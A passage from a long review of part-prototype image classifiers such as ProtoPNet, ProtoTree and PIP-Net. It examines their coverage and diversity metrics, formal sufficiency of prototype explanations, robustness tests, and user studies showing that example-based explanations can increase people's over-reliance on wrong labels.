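coverage = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If 6 of 10 prototypes fall on labelled parts but reach only 3 of the 15, coverage is 2 × 0.6 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.30. Diversity is

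1 − (redundancy + imbalance) / 2,

where redundancy is the average overlap between prototypes on the same part, and imbalance measures how unevenly the prototypes are spread over the parts. An overlap of 0.4 and an imbalance of 0.8 would give a diversity of 0.4.

| Network (DenseNet-161 encoder) | Accuracy | Coverage | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 76.13% | 0.443 | 0.152 |
| DAPL | 81.57% | 0.589 | 0.277 |
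| DAPL with bird masks | 81.69% | 0.596 | 0.427 |

The separate heads improved both measures, but more than half of the total gain in diversity came from the masks. Some background was useful, since accuracy was 82.02% when Lin and Wright allowed a moderate amount of it and 80.79% when they allowed almost none.

High coverage means that the boxes fall on bird parts, but the network may also rely on other parts of the image. The mask penalises a prototype only for where it responds, so the vector of a wing patch can still carry information about the leaves around the wing. If it does, the masks would hide the kind of bias that ProtoTree's leaf prototype exposed.

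The gain in accuracy also depends on the baseline. DAPL scores 5.6 points higher than the ProtoPNet that Lin and Wright trained, but only 1.6 points higher than the 80.1% that Chen and colleagues reported for the same encoder. Jia and colleagues list 83.3% for ProtoPNet with this encoder, using larger images. Differences of a few points between papers are therefore weak evidence about which design is better.

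### Prototypes from a frozen network

All these networks train the encoder along with the prototypes, so the latent space adapts to the prototypes. In *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026) instead use a vision transformer already trained on other images and leave its parameters unchanged. They apply it to images of the digestive tract, each divided into 196 patches. For each class, a clustering program sorts the training patches into 5 to 15 groups by their latent vectors and makes the centre of each group a prototype.

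To calculate how similar a new patch is to a prototype, the program divides the patch's distance from that prototype by the sum of its distances from all prototypes, then subtracts the result from 1. For distances of 1, 2 and 5, the similarities are 0.875, 0.75 and 0.375. The program rescales the similarities and describes them in words such as "low" and "high". It then classifies each patch with rules that compare the evidence for the classes, and classifies the whole image by a vote over the patches' classes.

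On one set of endoscopy images, this method had an area under the curve (AUC) of about 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On another, it came within a few points of classifiers trained on the same vectors, as long as the transformer had been trained on endoscopy images. The gap was wider when the transformer had been trained on everyday photographs. The method's performance therefore depends on the latent space that the developer starts with.

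The method also has weaknesses as an explanation. Its similarity score is relative, so a patch at distance 1 from all three prototypes gets the same score, 0.67, as a patch at distance 100 from all three. A display could therefore show the second patch as fairly similar to tissue it does not resemble at all. When only whole images are labelled, the program treats every patch of an abnormal image as abnormal, so a prototype of "abnormal" tissue may show healthy tissue.

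### Interpretable by design

Cynthia Rudin, one of ProtoPNet's developers, argued in a 2019 essay that people making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining black-box models and use interpretable ones instead. A post hoc explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be equivalent to it, she reasoned, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. At its strongest, the case for part-prototype networks runs like this:

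1. The similarity scores and weights that a viewer sees are the numbers the network adds up, so no second model can disagree with the first.
2. After projection, each prototype is the latent vector of a real training patch, so its picture is not an artist's impression.
3. These networks can be about as accurate as ordinary ones, so a developer gives up little by using them.

The third premise has become easier to defend since 2019. Jia and colleagues' network classified birds more accurately than an ordinary network with every encoder they tested, though specialised black-box classifiers were still slightly more accurate, at up to 89.2%.

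*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of part-prototype models, gives three reasons for calling ProtoPNet interpretable: the final layer is a simple linear model, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful and representative parts of the data. The architecture guarantees the first two, but they support a narrower conclusion than "interpretable". Nothing guarantees the third, as the background patches and repeated wings show.

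The calculation also becomes transparent only after the encoder has finished. A viewer can see that a woodpecker's head contributed 6.499, but not why it contributed that much instead of 2, because that depends on the encoder's parameters, which are as hard to read as those of any deep network. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that ProtoPNet is interpretable only if two patches look similar to the network exactly when they look similar to a person. They found patches that looked similar to the network but not to a person, and others that looked similar to a person but not to the network. Rudin's argument does not rule out these mismatches, because an explanation can report the network's calculation correctly and still mislead a person about what the patches have in common.

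In the robin example, a prototype on the watermark would put a box in the corner of the photograph, and the viewer could see at once that something was wrong. But a box on the breast, like a heatmap, would show little about which feature of the breast mattered. Nauta and colleagues found the same problem in ProtoTree, where it was not always clear why the model rated a patch as similar to a prototype. They suggested also showing whether colour or shape mattered most.

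## Computational tests of what prototypes explain

The display beside a ProtoPNet classification shows only part of the calculation. A network for 200 bird species adds up 2,000 weighted scores, but a viewer typically sees only the ten or so highest. Researchers can test what this display explains without human participants. They can calculate whether those ten scores are enough to determine the output. They can also alter photographs and measure how the scores change, to test whether a match depends on what it appears to.

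### A royal beak on an emperor penguin

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an invented network that uses five prototypes to tell emperor penguins from royal penguins. The table gives the prototypes' weights in the final layer and their similarity scores for two photographs.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score, photograph 1 | Score, photograph 2 |
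|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

For the first photograph, emperor gets 10 + 30 + 7 = 47 and royal gets 5 + 80 + 30 = 115, so the output is royal penguin. For the second, emperor gets 60 + 70 + 7 = 137 and royal still gets 115, so the output is emperor penguin. A display that shows only the best match gives a royal penguin's beak, with a score of 8, as the explanation both times. Two inputs fit this explanation but receive different classes, so the explanation is not sufficient.

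Soria and colleagues propose a replacement, the abductive latent explanation. It is a set of facts about an input's latent representation, chosen so that every input for which those facts hold gets the same class. The explanation lists similarity scores. Earlier explanations of this kind listed pixels and carried the same guarantee, but a list of pixels means little to a person, and finding a minimal one can take an impractical amount of computing.

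The simplest way to build one is to add prototypes one at a time, from the highest score down. After each addition, the program works out the worst case. The listed prototypes keep their scores. Each of the others could have any score from 0 up to the lowest one listed, so the program gives it the score that most helps the rival class.

If only the royal beak is listed for the first photograph, the other four prototypes could each score anywhere from 0 to 8. In the worst case, emperor gets 80 + 80 + 56 = 216 and royal gets 40 + 80 = 120, so a classification of royal penguin is not guaranteed. Adding the emperor's neck patch, which scored 3, limits the remaining three prototypes to scores of at most 3. The worst case is then 30 + 30 + 21 = 81 for emperor and 15 + 80 = 95 for royal, which guarantees royal penguin. The second photograph no longer fits the list, because its neck patch scored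 7.

The guarantee makes the explanation less clear. The second item on the list, a weak match to an emperor's neck, is evidence against the output. It is included only because its low score caps every score below it, and a viewer might not see why it counts as a reason.

### How many prototypes a guarantee needs

Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven image collections, starting with ten prototypes per class. The table shows how many of the top prototypes the program had to list, on average, to guarantee the output.

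| Images | Prototypes at the start | All predictions | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | none sampled |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pets | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

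Only the digits needed fewer than ten prototypes on average. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all the standard explanations from these networks are misleading, but the averages do not support so strong a claim. Correctly classified cars needed 12.3 prototypes on average, so many individual cars may have needed fewer than ten. An insufficient explanation also still reports correct scores, and it misleads only a viewer who takes it as a guarantee of the output. Neither point matters much for birds, because the gap between the ten prototypes shown and the 239 needed is so large. A viewer cannot deduce the output from ten matches, and 239 are too many to study.

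In every collection whose sample included wrong predictions, those predictions needed more prototypes than correct ones. For cars, they needed more than eleven times as many, and the roughly one-tenth of predictions that were wrong account for over half of the overall average. This is probably because a wrongly predicted class usually leads its rivals by less, so the program has to pin down more scores to rule them out. Soria and colleagues suggest using the size of the explanation as a sign of uncertainty. The lead might be just as good a sign and is much easier to compute, but they do not compare the two.

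The worst case is too pessimistic if no real photograph produces that combination of scores. The second penguin has the same weakness, since its scores are invented. Soria and colleagues partly address this by using the distances between prototypes. If a patch is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from another, the patch must be between 4 and 6 from the second, which rules out many scores. For CIFAR-10, this reduced the average explanation from 41.4 prototypes to 8.7.

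The same refinement did not help with larger pictures, where the program has to reason about every patch separately. The bird network compares 49 patches with 2,000 prototypes, giving 98,000 pairs. Explanations for correctly classified birds needed 671 of these pairs on average, and those for wrongly classified birds needed all 98,000. Soria and colleagues regard the size of these explanations as a finding about the networks rather than a fault in the method. That seems mostly right, but the bounds are still loose, so the true minimum could be lower.

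### Other architectures

*Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, August 2026) extended the method to networks that measure similarity in other ways. The table shows the average number of top prototypes needed for bird photographs and the spread around each average.

| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes needed |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 ± 218 |
| ProtoPNet with Gaussian prototypes | 81.4% | 95 ± 211 |
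| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 ± 44 |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 ± 156 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 ± 38 |

PIP-Net needed far fewer prototypes than ProtoPNet at almost the same accuracy, partly because of its design. Its scores cannot exceed 1 and its weights cannot be negative, so the total for any rival class has a fixed maximum. Suppose the predicted class has two prototypes with weights of 10 and 8 and scores of 0.9 and 0.8, for a total of 15.4. A rival with weights of 6 and 5 could reach at most 11, even with perfect matches, so the predicted class's two prototypes are enough to rule it out.

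The spread is larger than the average for three of the five networks, so most photographs probably need few prototypes, while a minority need a great many. The ranking also changes with the images. For flowers, TesNet needed 295 prototypes and ProtoPNet 199. Results can differ even between networks of the same design. The ProtoPNet in the earlier study needed 239 prototypes for birds, and this one needed 314. These numbers describe particular trained networks, so they are only rough evidence about designs.

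A short list of scores is also not yet an explanation a person can use. The guarantee is that any photograph with these scores will get this class. To apply it to a new photograph, a viewer would have to tell by looking which prototypes the network will match it to and how strongly.

### Birds with and without compression

Hoffmann and colleagues tested whether patches that look alike to a person also look alike to a ProtoPNet. They used JPEG compression, which shrinks image files and leaves traces that people barely notice. They compressed all the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen bird species to 20% quality and left those of the other 100 species unchanged. A real dataset could have similarly uneven compression if its pictures came from several sources.

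They trained three ProtoPNets on these photographs, each with a different encoder. Then they took compressed test photographs that a network classified correctly, noted the score of the best-matching prototype, and gave the network the uncompressed version of the same picture. The two versions look nearly identical, but in the paper's examples the score dropped sharply. The highest-scoring prototypes also generally differed between the two versions.

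The effect on accuracy was just as large. The table compares these networks with ordinary ProtoPNets and with a third set, described below, that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to try to fix the problem.

| Encoder | Half the species compressed, test photographs to match | Same network, original test photographs | Ordinary ProtoPNet, original test photographs | Random compression in training, original test photographs |
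|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 75.8% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 79.6% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 76.4% | 76.3% |

Only about half of the test photographs differ between the first two columns. If the network was equally accurate on both halves to begin with, its accuracy on the half that changed fell from about 80% to between 9% and 18%. The network had come to rely heavily on the traces of compression to recognise those species. With the traces present, the networks did better than ordinary ones, presumably because the traces showed which half of the species a bird belonged to.

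This is the same problem as with the watermarked robin, except that here no viewer could spot the cause. The display matched one bird's head with another, and neither patch revealed that the file format affected the score. The experiment is strong evidence that a plausible match can hide the real reason for a high score. It does not show how often this happens, because Hoffmann and colleagues introduced the problem deliberately.

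To correct for this, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed each training picture with a probability of 50%, regardless of species, so that compression traces no longer indicated the species. The scores became much steadier, although some erratic behaviour remained. They say that their countermeasures reduce accuracy, but this one reduced it by at most two percentage points on original photographs. The greater difficulty is that a developer has to suspect compression before she can correct for it.

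In a second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues tried to move a match to a different part of the picture by altering photographs too slightly for people to notice. In one example, the network matched a prototype of a bird's head with the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the real head had received. For each network, they tried to move each of the five best matches in 200 correctly classified photographs. At least one match moved in 99.5% of the photographs for ResNet-18 and 93.0% for ResNet-34.

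Adversarial training, which includes deliberately altered pictures in the training data, reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%. But it also lowered accuracy on normal photographs, from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%.

The usual reply is that every deep network is vulnerable to such alterations, which rarely arise by chance. Hoffmann and colleagues accept that the weakness is well known and say that only its application to explanations is new. The compression result matters more for ordinary use because it requires no ill intent, but the result on deliberate alterations also matters when someone has a motive to tamper with the classifier. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds Look Like Cars*, found that deliberate manipulation can make prototypes uninformative or misleading.

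### The region behind the score

A viewer also relies on the box being in the right place. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree normally place the box by enlarging the grid of scores to the size of the image, but a score can depend on pixels outside the box.

In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) tested the boxes by blacking out the pixels that a display marked as most important, up to 2% of the photograph, and measuring how much of the similarity score was left. If the display marks the right pixels, the score should drop sharply. They compared the standard display with randomly chosen pixels and with prototype relevance propagation (PRP), which traces a score back through the encoder to the pixels that produced it.

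For a ProtoTree trained on birds, the standard display did little better than chance. Blacking out its pixels left 98% of a prototype's score on average, compared with 99% for random pixels and 78% for the pixels chosen by PRP. For a ProtoPNet trained on photographs cropped to the bird, the standard display did much better than chance and only somewhat worse than PRP, leaving 39% of the score compared with 77% for random pixels and 31% for PRP. This may be because the bird fills most of a cropped photograph, so the display is more likely to fall on it.

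The 77% for random pixels also shows a weakness of the test. Scattered black dots lower the score wherever they fall, so a drop is only partly evidence that the display marked the right place. Comparing the methods with one another avoids most of this problem.

*Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the study, describes a test on one photograph. Removing the pixels marked by the standard display barely changed the score, but removing the 0.5% of the picture that prototypical relevance propagation (PRP) ranked highest cut it to about 2% of its original value.

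#### Was the leaf really a leaf?

Misplaced boxes can make a network look biased when it isn't. Xu-Darme and colleagues used outlines of the birds to count the patches that showed background, meaning that less than 5% of the patch overlapped the bird. With the standard display, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9% of the matching patches in test photographs seemed to show background. With PRP, only 0.5% of the prototypes (a single one) and 0.5% of the matching patches did.

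This casts doubt on whether ProtoTree used the green leaf to tell grey catbirds from black terns. The box may have marked the leaf even though the score came largely from the bird next to it. The example is therefore weaker evidence than it first appeared that showing parts helps developers find biases.

ProtoTree may still use backgrounds. A patch can pass the 5% test even if nine-tenths of it is foliage. The patches also contained only the 2% of pixels that PRP ranked highest, whereas about 7% of the photograph had to be removed before ProtoTree's scores fell below a fifth of their original value. The rest of that 7% could include leaves or sky. In one example, Xu-Darme and colleagues say only that the network was "also taking the bird into account", besides the branches in the box. Painting out the leaf and measuring the score again would be a more direct test.

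Xu-Darme and colleagues also cite earlier work on PRP which found the opposite error, that ProtoPNet's display can hide a real dependence on something like a watermark. If a prototype responded to the robin photographer's watermark, its box might therefore not appear in the corner, and the viewer would lose her best chance of noticing the dependence.

For ProtoPNet, the choice of display mattered less. With a ResNet-50 encoder, 2.1% of prototypes showed background under the standard display and 1.4% under PRP. With VGG-19, the shares were 15.4% and 10.0%, so some of the prototypes that appeared to show background probably did.

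Developers can fix the display without retraining the network, since PRP changes only the picture shown to the viewer. The fault is probably widespread, because ProtoPool, TesNet and Deformable ProtoPNet reuse the same code.

#### Changing what lies outside the box

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, left the pixels inside the box unchanged and searched for small changes outside it that would lower the score as far as possible. If the score depended only on the pixels inside the box, no such change could affect it.

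Two of their measures describe what happens to the match. One is the relative fall in the score, so a drop from 4 to 1 counts as 0.75. The other is the movement of the box,

location change = 1 − (area shared by the old and new boxes) / (area covered by either).

If two boxes of 100 pixels each share 50 pixels, together they cover 150, so the location change is 1 − 50/150 = 0.67. Other measures track whether prototypes of other classes overtake the original one and whether accuracy falls.

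In one example, the score dropped by 75% although nothing inside the box had changed. This proves that the score can depend on pixels outside the box, but it is a worst case. It does not show how much those pixels contributed to the score of the unaltered photograph, which is closer to what the deletion test measures.

Sacha and colleagues also propose changing how the network is trained. Each picture goes through the network twice, the second time with everything outside a prototype's region masked, and a loss penalises any difference between the two sets of similarity scores. They also hide up to six random rectangles in about half of the training pictures, which encourages the network to rely on small areas. They report that this training reduces the misalignment. PRP, by contrast, shows a viewer where the score came from but does not change the network's dependence on distant pixels.

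### Colour, shape or texture

Even a correctly placed box does not show which features inside it the network responds to. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, give the example of a prototype showing a white pelican's head, which could stand for the white neck, the orange of the beak or the beak's shape.

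Their method changes one characteristic of a photograph at a time and measures how far the similarity score falls. It shifts every hue to change the colour, so that a blue bird becomes purple, and warps the picture in waves to change the shape. It also smooths away fine texture, and reduces contrast and saturation by blending the picture with grey. Suppose a prototype scores 5 on the original photograph, 1.5 on the purple version and 4.8 on the warped one. Hue then has an importance of 3.5 and shape has an importance of 0.2, so the match depends mainly on colour.

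The method describes a prototype in general by averaging these differences over the training photographs, weighting each photograph by how well it matches the prototype. Without this weighting, the many photographs that do not contain the part would make every characteristic look unimportant. For example, if hue has an importance of 3 in a photograph with a match score of 6, and 0.1 in one with a score of 0.5, the plain average is 1.55 but the weighted average is (3 × 6 + 0.1 × 0.5) / 6.5, or about 2.8.

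For the pelican, hue and shape mattered. In a second example, the network gave a high score to a match between a green patch and one of a quite different colour, although a person would probably call them dissimilar. Texture, contrast and shape explained the score, and colour did not matter. The prototype came from a spotted catbird, so the network was apparently responding to the spots, whereas a viewer who saw only the two patches would have looked for something green.

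Nauta and colleagues found that the results often agreed with what people can see in a prototype, and they consider the method most useful where the two disagree. The method changes the whole photograph, so it does not depend on where the box is, but a fall in the score might therefore come from changes to the background. The five characteristics also overlap, since smoothing away texture can soften edges too. A network that relied on traces of compression might appear to rely on texture, and a viewer would take that to mean plumage.

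Showing more patches also helps narrow down what a prototype stands for. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) proposes networks in which each prototype comes with several training patches instead of one, and reports accuracy comparable to that of the networks it modifies. If the patches are all the same shade of blue but differ in shape, the prototype probably stands for the colour. But as with the watermarked robins, more patches cannot show which of two features the prototype stands for if both appear in every patch.

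### Units that seem to stand for one thing

Several examples can share a feature that is not the one the network responds to. Researchers often infer what a single unit of a network represents from what the inputs that activate it most strongly have in common. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) tested this practice on BERT, a language model. For a given unit, the top sentences from one collection of texts often shared a clear theme, but those from another collection could share a different, equally clear theme. Anyone who looked at only one collection would have been confident about a concept that did not describe the unit in general.

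They traced the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences in its latent space and partly to the collections, each covering only a narrow range of possible sentences. Similarly, the pictures that most strongly activate a unit that responds to red might all be of robins in a collection of garden birds, and all of fire engines in a collection of street scenes.

PIP-Net is vulnerable to this problem because it illustrates its prototypes the same way. Its explanations were the shortest in the sufficiency tests on birds, but 18 prototypes help a viewer only if she understands what each one responds to. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking any interpretation of a unit on several datasets. For a bird classifier, that would mean collecting the top patches again from photographs taken by other people in other places.

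## Controlled experiments with lay participants

Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a ProtoPNet can match two patches for reasons that no viewer could see. Only experiments with people can show whether such displays help or mislead them in practice. Most participants so far have been members of the public doing short paid tasks online. Experimenters have asked them to judge whether a classifier's label is right, predict a model's output, or say which explanation they prefer.

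These tasks measure different abilities. A participant who knows what a lorikeet looks like can reject the label "lorikeet" for another bird without learning anything about the classifier. Predicting the model's output is closer to what Mann means by understanding, but fewer experiments have tested it.

### Judging bird classifications without the names

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 950 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. They compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with GradCAM and BagNet, which both produce heatmaps. GradCAM highlights the regions that contributed to an ordinary network's output, while BagNet is a network that scores small regions of a picture separately and adds up the scores. Participants judged classifications of birds, which are hard for non-experts, and the experimenters left out the species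 names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

In one task, participants saw one explanation at a time and rated how confident they were that the classification was correct. The table shows how often they accepted it.

| Method | Correct classifications accepted | Wrong classifications accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
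| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong classifications with every method. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias and conclude that explanations create trust even when the model is wrong. Participants did over-rely on the model, but the study cannot establish that the explanations caused this, because no group judged the same classifications without them. Kim and colleagues left out such a group because its members, without species names or explanations, would have had no relevant information.

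The last column better measures whether an explanation helped, because someone who accepted everything would score 0. ProtoPNet did best on this measure, but its lead over BagNet was too small to mean much given how much participants varied.

Participants did best with GradCAM in another task. They saw explanations for four possible classes of the same photograph and had to pick the correct class, with a 25% chance of guessing it. When the classifier was right, they succeeded in 71.2% of trials with GradCAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree.

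GradCAM's lead does not show that heatmaps are better for spotting errors, because the classifier was right on these photographs and participants could succeed by noticing which class it favoured. When the classifier behind the heatmaps was wrong, participants found the correct class in only 26.4% of trials, about as often as by guessing. When asked instead which class that classifier had output, they were right in 53.6%. Participants could apparently tell from the heatmaps which class the classifier favoured, but not whether that choice was justified. The four-way test of ProtoPNet used only photographs that ProtoPNet had classified correctly, so it doesn't show how well people can recognise the right answer when ProtoPNet is wrong.

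The experimenters also simplified the prototype displays after pilot tests. Participants saw ProtoPNet's pairs of matching patches without most of the technical detail. For ProtoTree, they followed the model's path through the tree and made the last two decisions themselves by judging whether a part was present. They had little trouble with decision trees in general, since they correctly answered 86.5% of questions about a simple practice tree.

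Participants seem to have had difficulty with similarity. Their ratings of how well the patches matched had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's own scores. For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues found no significant relationship in either task, but this is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it sounds. The correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, with p-values of 0.49 and 0.12, which match a test on ten data points. A test that small would miss all but a very strong relationship. Kim and colleagues also expected agreement between people and the network to produce a negative correlation, so both results pointed towards some agreement.

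### Nearest neighbours against heatmaps

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) found that nearest neighbours helped people more than heatmaps did, at least with everyday objects. The 320 lay participants saw a photograph with an ordinary network's label and confidence, and judged the label right or wrong. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three training photographs of the predicted class that were closest to the input in the network's latent space. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for photographs from ImageNet and for photographs of 120 dog breeds.

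| Shown besides the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

An extremal perturbation heatmap marks the pixels that most raise the network's confidence in its label. A separate program produced the heatmap of the most noticeable object without using the classifier, yet people did about as well with it as with GradCAM. Any help that participants got from GradCAM in this task may therefore have been unrelated to how the network reached its decision. How accurately a heatmap located the labelled object was also a poor predictor of whether it helped, with correlations no higher than 0.22.

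For ImageNet, the advantage of neighbours over GradCAM was statistically significant. Nguyen and colleagues think that neighbours often helped people reject a wrong label because they looked different from the image being classified. In one example, the network labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, and the three lorikeets shown beside it had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. Neighbours could also help people accept a correct label, as when other animals partly hid some African hunting dogs and close-up photographs of the species helped people recognise them.

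With dog breeds, people did significantly worse when shown neighbours than when given no explanation. The wrong breed often looked almost the same as the right one, as with mountain dogs and Gordon setters, so the neighbours made the wrong label seem correct. This was especially a problem with adversarial images, which the experimenters had altered to make the network fail. Because of these images, about two-thirds of the labels in the experiment were wrong, so a tendency to accept labels greatly reduced participants' accuracy.

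Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how well people would do on unaltered dog photographs in their natural proportions. People shown neighbours did best, with 82.9% correct answers. A simple rule that accepted every label with at least 50% confidence scored 81.1%, which was better than people who had only the confidence score or a heatmap.

The 2021 experiment does not contradict HIVE, because the two studies gave participants different information. Nguyen and colleagues named the predicted class, and ImageNet contains many familiar objects, so participants could compare the neighbours with what they already knew. The yes-or-no question therefore tested their knowledge as well as the explanation. Kim and colleagues removed the names and used birds, and their prototype displays paired small parts instead of showing only whole photographs.

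Participants who received no explanation still saw a short definition of the class and three random training photographs of it, which the network had classified correctly with high confidence. The experiment compared typical examples alone with typical examples plus neighbours, so it does not show how people would perform with no examples.

### When examples increase over-reliance

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, tested whether marking the matching parts would help. Their classifier, CHM-Corr, finds the 50 training photographs most similar to the input, reorders them by how well their five best pairs of patches match, and outputs the most common class among the first 20. One group saw up to five training photographs of that class, with boxes around the matching patches. Another group saw neighbours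 from an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier, without boxes. About 60 people tested each method, and half of the labels they saw were wrong.

| Explanation, bird photographs | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 58.8% | 65.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 96.3% | 66.8% | 64.8% |
| Matching parts (CHM-Corr) | 86.0% | 46.6% | 69.7% |

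The 96.3% can be calculated from the other two figures in its row. People who saw neighbours accepted more labels of both kinds than people who saw no explanation. In one case, both classifiers mistook a bird of the genus *Sayornis* for an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw neighbours accepted the label, and all three who saw matching parts rejected it.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that neighbours are persuasive because they resemble the whole picture, whether or not the label is right. The photographs chosen by matching parts were more varied. Some of the boxes also fell on the background, and this visible fault may have helped people more than convincing photographs of birds did, by making them doubt the classifier.

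Each group judged a different classifier's labels on different photographs, so some of these differences may be unrelated to the explanations. The effect of the boxes is clearer, because one group saw CHM-Corr's explanations without the boxes. Their accuracy was 65.7%, four points lower than that of people who saw the boxes.

On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference. People without an explanation did best there, answering 81.6% correctly compared with 75.8% for those shown nearest neighbours, which reverses the 2021 result. The 2021 experiment is the better test of neighbours against no explanation, because all its groups judged the same network's labels.

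Whether the extra trust does harm depends on how often the classifier is wrong. If a share *a* of its labels are correct, the rates in the table imply that people would answer correctly

33.2 + 63.1*a* per cent of the time with neighbours, and

53.5 + 32.5*a* per cent of the time with matching parts.

Matching parts are better than neighbours only when *a* is below about 0.66. On the full set of test birds, the nearest-neighbour classifier was right 85.5% of the time and CHM-Corr 83.3%. At those accuracies, people would be right about 87% of the time with neighbours but only about 81% with matching parts, which is worse than accepting every CHM-Corr label. These estimates assume that people would accept labels at the same rates if errors were rarer, and that missing an error is no worse than rejecting a correct label, though for a tumour classifier it could be much worse.

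Text examples can increase over-reliance too. PROTOTEX (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) classifies a sentence by comparing it with 20 learned prototypes, and explains the result by showing the training sentences closest to the five most influential prototypes. The experimenters told participants that the model was wrong half the time, then asked them to judge whether sentences from news articles contained propaganda.

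Without help, participants were right 59% of the time. With the model's prediction and its examples, they were right 84% of the time when the model was right and only 26% when it was wrong. With examples alone, accuracy was 38% on the sentences the model got wrong. But showing five random training sentences also lowered accuracy, to 44%, so part of that drop may have come from distraction. The warning did not stop people from accepting the model's wrong predictions.

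Examples from other classes may reduce the problem. In *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), lay users relied less on wrong outputs and made more accurate decisions when they saw neighbours from several probable classes instead of only the top one. An image of an olive-sided flycatcher is less convincing as an explanation when a better match from another species is beside it. Similarly, Kuhn's Johnny needed to see geese and ducks to learn what a swan was.

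### Does a mismatch make people look more closely?

Karolczak and Stefanowski expect an odd prototype to make people stop and examine the output, as in the bee-eater example. HIVE's confidence ratings are consistent with this. The average rating for ProtoPNet fell from 3.0 for correct classifications to 2.4 for wrong ones, while GradCAM's fell only from 2.9 to 2.8 on the same birds. People may have noticed that some of ProtoPNet's matches looked poor.

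But people have to be able to see the mismatch between the examples and the image. Someone who can't tell a Gordon setter from a mountain dog has no reason to question a label that confuses the two. A program that retrieves the nearest cases of the predicted class also picks the ones least likely to look odd, so a clear mismatch is least likely when two classes look alike. Classifiers tend to confuse such classes, and people most need help with these errors.

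Closer scrutiny also led people to reject more correct labels. Those who saw CHM-Corr's matching parts rejected 14% of correct bird labels, compared with 10% for people without an explanation. Many of these mistakes happened when something in the photograph hid a distinguishing feature, such as the stripes on a field sparrow's belly.

The idea that a mismatch prompts scrutiny is a plausible explanation for some of these results, but it isn't established, because none of the experiments varied the mismatch itself. Researchers could test it directly by giving all participants the same photograph with the same wrong label, then showing half of them a prototype that matches the photograph well and the other half one that matches it badly.

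### Predicting what the model will do

Das and colleagues also asked participants to predict whether PROTOTEX would label a sentence as propaganda. People who saw the model's own examples were right 50% of the time, and people who saw random training sentences were right 43.3% of the time. Participants chose from two answers for yes, two for no and one for "no idea", so random guessing would be right 40% of the time.

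The difference seems to arise because the model's examples made people more willing to answer. Participants could not make a prediction in 23.3% of cases with random sentences, compared with 8% with the model's examples. When they did predict, they were right about 56% of the time with random sentences and 54% with the model's examples, while chance would give 50%. There is no sign that the examples made the predictions more accurate.

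Participants predicted the model's output correctly 57% of the time when the model was right and 43% when it was wrong. The same pattern would appear if they had ignored the model and given their own opinion of the sentence, since their opinion would tend to match the model's output when it was right. A test of understanding therefore needs plenty of cases where the model's output differs from a sensible person's answer, like the unmarked robins and watermarked sparrows.

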